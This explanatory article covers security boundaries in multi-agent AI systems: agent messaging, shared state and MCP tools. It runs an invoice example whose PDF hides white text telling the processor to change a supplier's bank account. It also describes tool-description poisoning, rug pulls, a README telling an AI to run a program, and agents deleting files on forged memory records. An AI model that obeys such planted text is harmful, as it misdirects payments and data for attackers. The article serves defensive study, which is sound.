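# Agent messages, shared state and tool interfaces as security boundaries in multi-agent AI systems

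## What are the three planes, and what does each one do?

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several AI agents divide up a job. An agent is a language model running in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until it reaches its goal or something stops it. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into action. According to *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' state, the harness in each round sends the model its context (all the text the model has to work from), interprets the output as a call to some tool, runs the tool and adds the result to the context for the next round. A tool is any function the harness can run at the model's request, such as a web search or a bank transfer.

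In a system with several agents, an orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator may be an agent itself or an ordinary program. The other agents tend to be specialists. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes a loan-underwriting system in which worker agents extract an applicant's data from documents, compute preliminary credit scores or draft risk assessments, and later agents check and consolidate the results.

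All these agents send each other messages, keep records and use tools. One way to analyse such a system is to treat the software behind each activity as a separate plane: the agent-to-agent (A2A) data plane for messages, the state management plane for records and the tool interface plane for tools.

### Planes in networks and in agent systems

The term "plane" comes from computer networking, where it means everything, across all the machines in a network, that does one kind of work. The control plane works out which way traffic should go, and the data plane, or forwarding plane, moves each packet of data along. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) sets out the vocabulary for networks in which software keeps the two apart, so that engineers can change the control logic without rebuilding the part that forwards packets.

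Likewise, in agent systems, one program on one server may contain parts of all three planes, and one plane may span several companies.

| Plane | What it carries | Who writes to it | Who reads from it | How long the contents last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A data plane | Tasks, replies, status reports, finished work | The agent that delegates and the agent that answers | The agent at the other end | For the length of the exchange, though both ends may keep copies |
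| State management plane | Conversation history, plans, checkpoints, long-term memory | Agents, and the harness or orchestrator on their behalf | The same agent later on, or any other agent with access | From a single conversation to years |
| Tool interface plane | Tool descriptions, calls, results | The tool's provider writes descriptions and results; the agent writes calls | The agent reads descriptions and results; the tool reads calls | Usually one call; lists of tools may sit in a cache for longer |

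The A2A data plane is broader than any one protocol. It includes text passed between two agents in the same program through a function call, as well as messages between agents in different firms. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes Buzz, an assistant that the cloud data company Eon built from several agents to answer questions about a customer's cloud inventory, sales records, support desk and call transcripts. When three of the specialist agents had to move out of the shared process, the team connected them through the Agent2Agent protocol, a public standard, to avoid writing a separate interface for each one.

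Data lifetimes vary most in the state management plane. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of how engineers build harnesses, groups memory, checkpoints, artifacts and conversation history together as state maintenance. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a workflow's state, from which work can resume after a crash or a pause. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies state by how long it persists. The active conversation window is the shortest-lived, followed by stores that last for one session, stores that persist across sessions, and learned patterns of tool use. Agents share much of this state. In the architecture that *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) reviews, they read from and write to a shared memory that holds background knowledge, the system's state and data for the current task.

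When another agent sends a message or a tool returns a result, the harness adds the text to the receiving model's context, where it becomes part of the conversation history. The state management plane therefore soon fills with material from the other two planes.

The tool interface plane carries tool descriptions as well as calls and results. Before an agent can use a tool, its model needs a description of what the tool does, and the tool's provider usually writes that description. Text from outside the system therefore reaches the model before any tool has run.

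Nobody appears to have published these three planes under these exact names, and they are best treated as one useful division among several. The closest match is the layered scheme in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which has separate layers for stored state, running tools and the interface between agents. "Data plane" is the least settled of the terms. The documentation for AGNTCY's *Data Plane* uses it for a system that routes and delivers messages between agents, which is close to the meaning here. *Software-Defined Agentic Serving* (2026) uses it for a thin layer underneath the agent protocols that adjusts how messages travel, for example whether they go out word by word or in batches. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses it for the place where a company enforces rules about which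 of its data an agent may touch, which does not involve messages between agents. The line between messages and tools is also a choice, since *SoK* (2026), a study of the attack surface of tool-using agents, lists messaging other agents as a tool.

The orchestrator has no row in the table because it works through all three planes. Adimulam and colleagues call the orchestration layer the control plane of a multi-agent system. This roughly matches the networking term, since the orchestrator decides which agent does what, but its decisions travel to the other agents as messages on the same A2A data plane as everything else.

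### An invoice to pay

Suppose a company wants to pay its suppliers' invoices without anyone retyping them. It runs an orchestrator and a reader agent that has one tool for opening email and another for extracting text from PDFs. A shared state store holds supplier records (including bank accounts), invoice statuses and workflow checkpoints. Payments go through an agent run by another firm, which the orchestrator can reach only over the Agent2Agent protocol.

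A supplier's invoice arrives by email as a PDF. It contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for whoever processes the invoice to change the supplier's bank account.

In the normal flow, no agent acts on that line. The reader agent opens the email, extracts the text of the PDF and treats all of it as material to summarise. It sends the orchestrator a short message with the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the due date. The orchestrator looks up the supplier's record in the shared store, takes the bank account from it, marks the invoice as approved and saves a checkpoint. It then sends the payments agent a payment request. When the confirmation arrives, the orchestrator marks the invoice as paid and stores the reference number.

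Two steps in this flow rely on public standards: the reader agent's use of its PDF tool and the orchestrator's communication with the payments agent.

### Reading the PDF: one MCP tool call

The reader agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that MCP reduces the number of connectors needed between AI models and tools. If every model needs its own connector to every tool, N models and M tools need N × M connectors. With a common interface, each model and each tool needs only one, so the total falls to N + M. For ten models and twenty tools, that is 30 connectors instead of 200.

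An MCP set-up has a host, clients and servers. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application that contains the agent; it coordinates the model, enforces security policies and obtains the user's consent. Servers provide the tools. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server, so the reader agent's host runs one client for the email server and another for the PDF server.

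The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the steps of a call. The client sends the PDF server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with each tool's name, description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. These go into the model's context. The model picks the extraction tool and supplies the file's location, and the client sends both to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server opens the file and returns its text, though the protocol also allows results to contain images, audio, links and structured data. The client then passes the result to the model. The result includes the white line because the extraction tool in this example keeps the characters but discards their colour.

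The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions in the version released on 28 July 2026, which changed what a tool call leaves behind. In earlier versions, a connection began with a handshake, and a server could use a session identifier to link requests. Now each request stands alone and carries its own protocol version and client details. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns a handle, a short string that the model must supply as an argument in the next call. The maintainers prefer handles to session state hidden in the transport because the model can see a handle and pass it from one tool to another.

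So MCP itself keeps no state, but the agents, hosts and servers that use it can. In the invoice example, the PDF server doesn't need to keep anything, but the extracted text, including the white line, stays in the reader agent's conversation history. The host may also keep the list of tools for as long as the server allows, which is five minutes in the specification's sample reply. If the server had issued a handle, the handle would be in the conversation history, and the data it refers to would stay on the server until the server deleted it under its own retention policy.

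### Paying the supplier: one A2A exchange

The orchestrator and the payments agent communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google introduced this open standard in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, that June. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the rules for version 1.0 were frozen on 12 March 2026, and the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August.

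Lotfi and colleagues divide a complete exchange into six stages. For the invoice they would go like this:

1. Discovery. The orchestrator fetches the payments agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed path on the payments firm's web domain. The card gives the agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The payments firm writes it, and signing it is optional.
2. Authentication. The orchestrator proves its identity by a method that the card lists, such as an API key or an OAuth 2.0 token. The credentials travel outside the message, in the transport layer, and they cover this one hop only.
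3. Initiation. The orchestrator sends a message with the amount, the account and the due date. For a quick question the payments agent could answer with a single message. A payment takes longer, so it opens a task, gives the task an ID and returns that ID together with a contextId, the identifier that groups messages and tasks into one continuing conversation.
4. Execution. The task moves from "submitted" to "working". The orchestrator can ask for the status now and then, hold open a stream of updates, or register a web address to which the payments agent posts any change. Unless the client asks otherwise, its opening call does not return until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare thinks this works well when the answer takes a few seconds, but badly when the job takes twenty minutes.
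5. Interruption. The payments agent needs a purchase order number and switches the task to "input required". The orchestrator finds the number in the shared store and sends it in a new message with the same task ID and contextId, and work resumes. An agent can also pause a task to ask for fresh authentication. A task may go through this stage many times or never.
6. Termination. The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. This one completes, and the payments agent returns an artifact, A2A's term for what a task produces: in this case a payment confirmation with a reference number.

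A task that has ended cannot restart. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* describes this as an advantage because clients can reliably refer back to a finished task and its messages and artifacts. If the company later has a question about the payment, the orchestrator opens a new task under the same contextId and can cite the earlier task by its ID.

A2A leaves more stored state than MCP does, and the other firm holds most of it. The task object in Google Cloud's *Task* reference has fields for status, artifacts, message history and contextId. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also lets an agent use the contextId to maintain internal state, conversation history or model context across interactions. An agent may clear old contexts on a schedule and should document any schedule it uses, but the specification sets no time limit.

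MuleSoft, which sells integration software, uses this freedom in a broker that gives each new task the earlier conversation whenever a caller reuses a contextId. If the payments agent worked that way and the orchestrator kept one contextId per supplier, the model handling next month's invoice would already have this month's exchange in its context.

The company has its own records of the payment, separate from the other firm's. The orchestrator's conversation history contains the messages it sent and the confirmation it received, and the shared store has the reference number.

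### Subordinate servers and opaque peers

In both MCP and A2A, a client sends a request to a server and gets a response. Lotfi and colleagues say the critical difference is trust. They describe MCP as vertical, connecting an agent to its tools, and A2A as horizontal, connecting agents as equals.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the host decides which servers to connect, what each one receives and whether a given call goes ahead. Under the protocol's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The PDF server in the example gets the location of a file, but not the supplier's record, the orchestrator's plan or the contents of the mailbox.

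Under the protocol, an MCP server can be a process on the same machine or a remote service, which may belong to a stranger. With such a service, the host controls what it sends and can inspect or discard what comes back, but it doesn't control how the server produces it. Lotfi and colleagues' description of MCP servers as "under full host control" is therefore too strong if read as a claim about what happens inside them.

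A remote A2A agent is a peer whose internal workings are hidden by design. The orchestrator gives the payments agent a task rather than a function to run, and the payments agent works out how to do it, possibly with its own MCP tools. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this opaque execution, meaning that agents cooperate based on the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. This is commercially useful because firms can work together without handing over their software.

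It also limits what a client can check. According to Ghumare, the client gets a card, a task ID and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. In the invoice example, the company also receives a confirmation with a reference number. The company would have to ask the payments firm whether the payments agent dealt with the bank directly or passed part of the job to another agent.

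## What makes the line between two planes a security boundary?

The details of the supplier's invoice cross several lines between tools, agents, stored records and firms before the invoice is paid. Security engineers call such a line a trust boundary when the parts on either side have different privileges or different owners, so the data crossing it has to be checked. Drawing the line on a diagram doesn't ensure that the check happens. If the orchestrator will copy any account number it receives into the supplier's record, the line between the A2A data plane and the state management plane provides no security.

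*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between capability gating, which decides which tools an agent gets, and per-call authorisation, which decides whether a particular call may go ahead with the values in it. The paper audits the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build these systems. It finds that all of them gate capabilities by default, but none authorises the values in each call unless developers add that step themselves.

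In a demonstration with a mock merchant system, a fixed model output proposed changing a payout account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain's standard code ran the call because the tool existed and the argument had the right type. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through a small program that checked the account against a list the operator had written in advance, and the program blocked it. The list has to be stored where no model can write to it, directly or indirectly, because otherwise the planted text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the list.

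### Instructions and data in one text

The model shouldn't do the checking because it can't reliably tell a command from the material it works on, whereas ordinary software often can. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the two attacks, which look alike. In SQL injection, someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's text apart so that the database never treats the text as a command.

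A language model has no equivalent. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the PDF as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and predicts what comes next. Prompt injection is text planted by an attacker that the model follows as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives in content the model was only meant to process, like the white line in the invoice. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Filtering for suspicious phrases does little, because an attacker can always rephrase. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

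Models get some information about where text came from, because the software around them marks off system prompts, user turns and retrieved material. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested whether models' internal activations reflect those markers. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of four open-weight models identified the source format of a text with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was already near its ceiling at the very start of the network, and it fell to chance when Leong removed the markers. This suggests the classifiers were detecting formatting and position. The experiments don't show that the models use even this information when they decide whether to act.

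Models' behaviour varies a great deal with the set-up. In one of Leong's tests, a file-management agent found a forged record in its memory, under an official-looking header, telling it to delete a directory. The system prompt did not forbid deletion. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, called the delete tool in 100% of trials. In a separate test with varied wordings and a system prompt that granted read-only access, 15 models called it in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. Because the second test changed both the prompts and the policy, the gap can't be attributed to either one alone. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a sweep of 27 models under attacks disguised as part of the user's task. Cheaper models attempted an unauthorised call about 60% of the time on average, and flagship models about 19%. These attempts took place in a sandbox, where the harness blocked any real effect.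 A model that usually refuses is useful, but the attacker chooses the wording of the attack.

Authenticating the sender does not establish whether anyone wants the resulting action. Leong also built a reference monitor, a program outside the model that checks every incoming record and every outgoing tool call. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. Such code should do this every time, so the result shows that it works as designed but is little evidence of how it would handle attackers who adapt. Leong then gave a valid token to a deputy, a component acting on someone else's behalf. In 31 of 42 trials, the deputy caused files to be deleted within the token's scope. The credentials were genuine, and the monitor had no way to check whether anyone wanted those files deleted.

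Suppose the reader agent copies the white line from the invoice into its summary and the harness signs the message. The orchestrator can use the valid signature to verify that the message came from the reader agent and was not altered on the way, but the message still contains a sentence the attacker wrote.

### The confused deputy

The deputy in Leong's experiment takes its name from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in that same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

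Nobody had broken a rule. The compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would have held a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have had to supply one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

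*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the agent version into symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acting for a user on some target is a confused deputy when

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

For example, an employee who can't access the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, answers. Under this definition, the command comes from an authenticated user. David C uses the term more broadly, for any privileged component that a less privileged attacker can coerce into acting for them. The broader sense fits the invoice better because the supplier has no account on the company's system and never addresses an agent directly.

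In a multi-agent system, the agent that reads untrusted content may not be the one whose privileges are misused. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes an agent with few privileges that retrieves untrusted content, summarises it and forwards the summary to an agent with more. In the invoice example, the reader agent cannot edit a supplier's record, but the orchestrator can. If the summary includes an attacker's false claim that the supplier has moved to a new bank, the orchestrator may use its own valid permission to update the record and then send the payments agent a valid request. The payments agent would then send the money to the attacker, even though every agent had stayed within its permissions.

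David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", argues that redesigning permissions won't fix this, and recommends ordinary code that limits what the system can do once the model has gone wrong. Mellafe Zuvic's list of accounts is a control of this kind. It stops the payout even though the model is as easy to deceive as before. Such a control works best when the operator knows the permitted values in advance. When a supplier changes banks, someone has to update the list by a route that no agent's text can influence, for instance by phoning the supplier on a number already on file.

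### Testing a plane for injected instructions

Three questions give a working test of whether a plane is an attack surface for injected instructions:

1. Can text that an attacker has influenced end up in the plane?
2. Does a model later read that text?
3. What authority does the reader hold?

The first two determine whether there is a surface, and the third determines how much damage it can do. Lecture slides from UT Austin use a similar scheme, credited to OpenAI, that pairs an untrusted source, such as an email or web page, with a dangerous "sink", such as a command line or cloud service.

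All three planes in the invoice system have such a surface. The PDF tool returns the white line to the reader agent, which can only open emails and extract text. The reader agent's summary then reaches the orchestrator, which can edit supplier records and request payments. If the orchestrator copies a sentence from the summary into a notes field in the supplier's record, any agent that later opens the record will read that sentence too. The supplier has never had access to the shared store, but the first question is about influence, so text that two agents have copied or reworded still counts.

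It is easy to underestimate an agent's authority by looking at it alone. The reader agent has no dangerous tools, but the orchestrator acts on what it sends. David C repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. This rule is easy to apply to the reader agent, but the orchestrator reads a summary of the supplier's document, so applying the rule strictly there would stop the company from paying anyone. One solution is to restrict the messages between the two agents. If ordinary code accepts only an invoice number, an amount, a date and a supplier from an existing list, the message cannot include a sentence about a new bank.

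If the answer to the second question is no, the store comes off the list. For example, if an invoice's status can only be "received", "approved" or "paid", and only ordinary code reads it, no model will read planted instructions there, although the status can still be false.

False or slanted data can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation and distinguishes it from cases where an agent mistakes data for a command. An agent must read data to decide, so whoever writes the data can influence the decision. For example, an invoice with an inflated total and a false claim that a manager has approved it contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would let it through. The test still finds the route, because the invoice travels by the same one as the white line.

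Flaws in how ordinary code reads data need separate inspection. One example is unsafe deserialisation, in which a program turns saved bytes back into working objects and, with some file formats, runs any code hidden among them. Mellafe Zuvic mentions it as a danger of poisoned model files. The paper also reports that an early version of its own checking program, which compared each payment with a ceiling, let through the special value NaN ("not a number"). A stricter range check fixed the bug. Leong's sandbox tests included 34 deletion attempts through symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. A check that looked only at the text of the path would have missed these attempts.

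None of these attacks requires misleading a model, and each stops working once a programmer fixes the code. One file can contain both kinds of flaw. A workflow checkpoint, for example, might contain a sentence that misleads the agent resuming from it and an encoding that attacks the program loading it, in which case removing the sentence would still leave the program exposed.

### Other ways to divide the system

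The three planes describe where text sits or travels, while *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens along the way. The paper is a systematisation of knowledge (SoK), which is security researchers' term for a review. It covers 197 works and sorts attacks by the adversary's starting position, the interfaces an attack crosses and the harm it does. An interface here is a step at which information, state, decisions, authority or control passes from one participant to another.

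| Interface | What happens | In the invoice example | Closest plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | A user, agent or piece of data enters the system | The PDF arrives | Tool interface plane, in this case |
| Message transfer | Information moves between participants | The reader agent sends its summary | A2A data plane |
| State propagation | Stored information affects a later step | The orchestrator looks up a bank account | State management plane |
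| Authority transfer and action | A participant delegates or uses a privilege | The orchestrator requests a payment | A2A data plane for delegation, tool interface plane for tool calls |
| Collective commitment | Several outputs become one decision | Absent, unless two agents must both approve | None |
| Detection and intervention | The system monitors, blocks or reverses a step | A check on changed bank accounts | None; a check can sit on any plane |

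The last two rows show problems that a division by plane leaves out. If two agents approve a payment after reading the same poisoned record, their votes amount to one piece of evidence, no matter how secure the channel that carried them was.

Yang and colleagues' four adversary positions help with the first question of the test by identifying who might be doing the writing. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system, like the supplier with the white text. A user-level adversary works through an authorised user's interface. A member adversary controls one of the participating agents, such as the payments agent. An infrastructure adversary controls something the participants share, such as the orchestrator or the state store. Position alone doesn't determine what an attacker can do, and Yang and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's abilities as well.

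Krti Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* starts from a company's existing security controls. A reasoning plane decides whether an action is allowed, based on the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. Four other planes carry out the decision: network, identity, endpoint (the machine or runtime where the action takes place) and data. A message between two agents appears as a link in the delegation chain and as network traffic, but has no plane of its own.

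Tallam argues that there should be "five and only five" planes, because removing any one leaves a class of threat with no remedy. Without the identity plane, for example, the system could not issue credentials limited to what the reasoning plane had allowed. Tallam sees no need for a sixth plane because the five already cover the seven threats in the paper's threat model, including prompt injection, tool calls that are harmless individually but harmful in sequence, and abuse of delegated authority.

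The two halves of the argument rest on different lists of threats. Tallam justifies the endpoint plane by pointing to compromised hosts, missing attestation (proof of what a machine is running) and configuration drift, none of which is among the seven threats. Tallam also says that the seven are not exhaustive, excludes denial of service and the model's own behaviour, and rejects a separate model plane because model behaviour is outside the architecture. So "only five" holds for the chosen scope, and a different scope could give another number. Showing that a function is needed also doesn't prove that it needs its own plane. An engineer could merge the network and endpoint planes, keep every control in both, and have four planes.

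Tests have not settled the matter either. Tallam's reference implementation computed the correct limits on authority for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, but it simulates the agent and the four enforcement planes, and Tallam leaves testing the full system to later work. The part of the argument about partial views is more persuasive. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to email an outsider, so a separate check on each act will pass both. Detecting the leak requires checking the two acts together. This is equally true of a system with one guard on each of three planes.

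*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* makes a stronger claim about partial views. It divides an agent system into seven layers and presents a theorem that a control at one layer has no power to detect an attack localised at another. The theorem covers only localised attacks, and the planted line in the invoice may not be one. It can pass through a tool result, a message and a stored record, and a suitable check at any of those points could catch it.

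*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) uses two planes. The Control & Governance Plane decides what should happen and under whose authority, and the Runtime & Coordination Plane carries it out. Messages, memory and tool calls all fall mainly into the second plane, so the scheme does not separate them as the three-plane division does. Its main boundary is between deciding on an action and carrying it out, and Mellafe Zuvic places the list of accounts at the same boundary. Sharma and Shah distinguish authentication, which identifies an actor, from authority, which defines what that actor may do, and they require that an agent never delegate more authority than it holds. The separation between the planes is logical, and a small system may run both in a single process. Sharma and Shah propose this architecture without claiming that it outperforms others.

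None of these schemes is wrong for having a different number of planes. Dividing a system into messages, state and tools helps find the places where planted text can remain until it is read. It helps less in deciding who may authorise a payment, where a separate governance plane works better.

### Does the failure need more than one agent?

Yang and colleagues warn that an attack that succeeds against a multi-agent system might also have worked on one agent alone, so the interaction between agents isn't necessarily the cause. They distinguish four kinds of failure. An inherited failure stays much the same when the interaction is removed. An amplified failure could happen without interaction, but interaction makes it more likely, more lasting or more harmful. A composition-induced failure appears only when agents or steps combine, as when fragments of a prompt are harmless until an agent joins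 them. The fourth kind concerns something that exists only among several participants, such as collusion.

They propose a matched comparison with a single agent to tell an inherited failure from an amplified one. In the invoice example, a researcher would give one agent the email, PDF, record and payment tools, show it the same PDF many times, and count how often it changes the bank account. If it does so about as often as the three-agent system, the failure is inherited, and securing the messages between agents would not address the cause. Where no sensible single-agent version exists, the researcher keeps the whole system and changes only the relation being tested, for example by cutting one communication link.

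Few studies isolate the effect of interaction between agents. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works devoted to evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that dealt with inherited or amplified failures, six included a comparison with a single agent. Of the 36 that dealt with failures having no single-agent counterpart, 12 isolated the relation they were studying. Some works fall into both groups. The remaining studies still show that their attacks succeed under the conditions tested, but not how much the interaction contributed.

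The comparison is also hard to run because changing the number of agents tends to change other things. Merging the reader agent with the orchestrator removes a message, but it also removes a summary that might have dropped the white line, and it gives the agent that reads the PDF the power to pay. A lower success rate for the three-agent system could come from any of these differences. Yang and colleagues recommend varying one feature at a time where possible and reporting any others that changed with it. They also note that interaction sometimes makes a system safer.

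## How do injected instructions enter through tools?

The line of white text in the supplier's invoice enters through the output of a PDF tool, whether one agent handles the invoice or three do. Tool output is the most familiar route, but a tool's description reaches the model even earlier, and the tool's provider can change it after someone has approved it. An agent that has read planted text can also make a tool server do something for the attacker.

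### Documents, web pages and API replies

Anyone who can write content that a tool later fetches controls part of that tool's output. *SoK* calls such an attacker a malicious content provider. Examples are the author of a web page, the owner of a PDF and a third-party service that returns crafted replies. None of them needs an account on the target system. *SoK* puts compromised legitimate services in a separate class. In the invoice example, the company might be wary of a PDF from a stranger, but an invoice from a supplier's hijacked mailbox would come from the right address.

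The model sees this text only in the next round of its loop, after the call, so the harness can inspect or shorten it first. However, the harness may be unable to identify what to cut. In an example from *SoK*, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. One project's README contains an instruction for any AI reading it to download and run a program. The assistant has to read the README to set up the project, and the command-line tool it needs for the set-up can also run the attacker's program. If the harness saves the output to memory, the instruction may reappear in later tasks.

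*SoK* therefore excludes tool output from the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise would undermine the security of the whole system. The trusted computing base includes the sandboxes and schema validators around the tools, because they must keep working even when the model has followed a planted instruction.

### Tool descriptions and parameter schemas

A tool's provider writes both its description and its argument schema, and the model reads them before it calls any tool. The schema also contains ordinary language, such as parameter names and explanations of what to put in each field, so an attacker can hide an instruction in either one.

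The Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that its July 2026 release allows more elaborate schemas, including ones that refer to other schemas, but forbids software from automatically following references to outside addresses. Without that rule, a provider could show a reviewer a harmless schema and later change the content at an address it refers to.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied cross-tool description poisoning, in which the description of one tool makes an agent misuse another. Suppose the company gives its orchestrator a currency converter made by a stranger. The converter's description ends with an instruction to set the supplier's bank account to a certain number before any conversion. The invoice is in the company's own currency, so the orchestrator never calls the converter. But it has read the instruction and has permission to edit the supplier's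 record, so it could still change the account number.

Shi and colleagues write the choice of each action as

a_t ~ π(m_t, {d_k : k ∈ K}),

where a_t is the action at step t, π is the model that plans, m_t is what the agent remembers so far, K is the set of tools and d_k is the description of tool k. The attack replaces some of the descriptions and leaves the tools' code alone, so testing what the converter does would reveal nothing. Because the model sees every description at every step, a single poisoned one can influence each choice in the task.

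They tested the attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 76 tools for banking, Slack, travel and office work. They altered about 40% of the tools in each area, choosing ones that agents rarely use. The added text used an official tone and told the model to call another tool first. The aims were to send the attacker money, forward emails, post messages to a leak channel and book a hotel for the attacker.

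With no defence, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 10.31% of cases, which matches ten of the 97 tasks. The rate rose to 19.59% when Shi and colleagues instead poisoned four heavily used tools and added a lookalike of the payment tool. GPT-4o was easier to steer than GPT-4o-mini, perhaps because it was better at understanding and following instructions, including the attacker's. Five existing defences reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4o, but it remained relatively high. Agents under attack still completed most of the legitimate tasks, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

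Shi and colleagues propose a defence called Tool-Guard, based on what they call isolated planning. It works as follows:

1. Tool-Guard keeps two lists of tools, "Influenced" and "Others". At the start, every tool is in Others.
2. It asks the model for the next action twice, each time showing only the descriptions from one list. The model may also answer that no tool on the list is suitable.
3. If only one answer is a tool call, Tool-Guard takes that one. If both are, it picks by a fixed rule or at random.
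4. Before running the call, a language model makes two checks: whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far, and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier tool output. Neither check includes the tool descriptions.
5. If the call fails a check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to the Influenced list and plans again, at most twice for the same call.

A tool on the Influenced list is usually the victim. In the example, the tool that edits supplier records would go on this list, and from then on the model would consider it without seeing the converter's description. With MCP, Tool-Guard can move whole servers between the lists in the same way.

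Over five runs with Tool-Guard, the attack's success rate averaged 0.82% on GPT-4o-mini, 1.54% on GPT-4o and 0.40% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shi and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew how the defence worked and used PAIR, which automatically rewrites a prompt until it succeeds. Against GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate to 15.45% without the defence, but the rate with Tool-Guard was 2.06%, or two tasks. Compared with no defence, Tool-Guard used roughly 1.4 times as many tokens and took about 3.7 times as long.

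Most of the protection seems to come from the checks rather than the isolation. When Shi and colleagues removed the two lists and kept the checks, the attack success rate with GPT-4o stayed at 2.06%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed under attack fell from 58.76% to 26.80%. The separate lists let the agent continue its work after the checks stop a bad call.

These results come from models that newer ones have replaced, and the test with PAIR covered only GPT-4o-mini, one of the more resistant models in the study. Tool-Guard also leaves a gap because its second check accepts any value that an earlier tool returned. A bank account number from the white line in the PDF would pass that check, and only the first check could keep it out of the supplier's record.

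### Descriptions that change after approval

A tool's provider, or anyone who takes over the provider's server, can rewrite the tool's description after someone has approved it. The model sees the new version the next time the client fetches the list of tools. *Deep Dive MCP and A2A Attack Vectors for AI Agents* lists this trick, commonly called a "rug pull", among the main threats to agent systems.

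Since July 2026, a server's list of tools has come with a time limit for caching, `ttlMs`, and a `cacheScope` field, which indicates whether a client may share the list among users. Neither field records whether anyone has approved the list. With a short time limit, a poisoned description reaches the model sooner, and with a long one, it may stay in use after the provider has removed it. A host can protect its users by storing a fingerprint of each approved description and schema, and asking for approval again if the fingerprint changes.

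The July version also bars servers from giving different lists to different connections, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. This should make it easier to compare the list a reviewer approved with the one an agent receives, but a malicious server can ignore the rule.

Attackers do run such servers. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, they launched a data stealer and a clipboard hijacker before the agent's first tool call. This is ordinary malware that works without a model reading anything, and reviewing the descriptions might not have caught it. But it makes more plausible Shi and colleagues' assumption that an attacker can simply publish a server and wait for people to connect to it.

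### Making a tool server act

The model sends the arguments of a tool call to the server, which acts on them with its own access. In 2026 Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, reported server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaws in several organisations' MCP servers. In SSRF, an attacker gets a server to send a request to a place the attacker can't reach.

Suppose an MCP server inside a company's network offers a tool that fetches web pages. An attacker plants an instruction in a document, which leads the agent reading it to pass an internal address to the tool. The server makes the request and may return the reply to the agent. On many cloud machines, a request to the fixed address 169.254.169.254 can return credentials for the company's cloud account. The server is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but the attacker exploits its position in the network rather than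 its right to write files.

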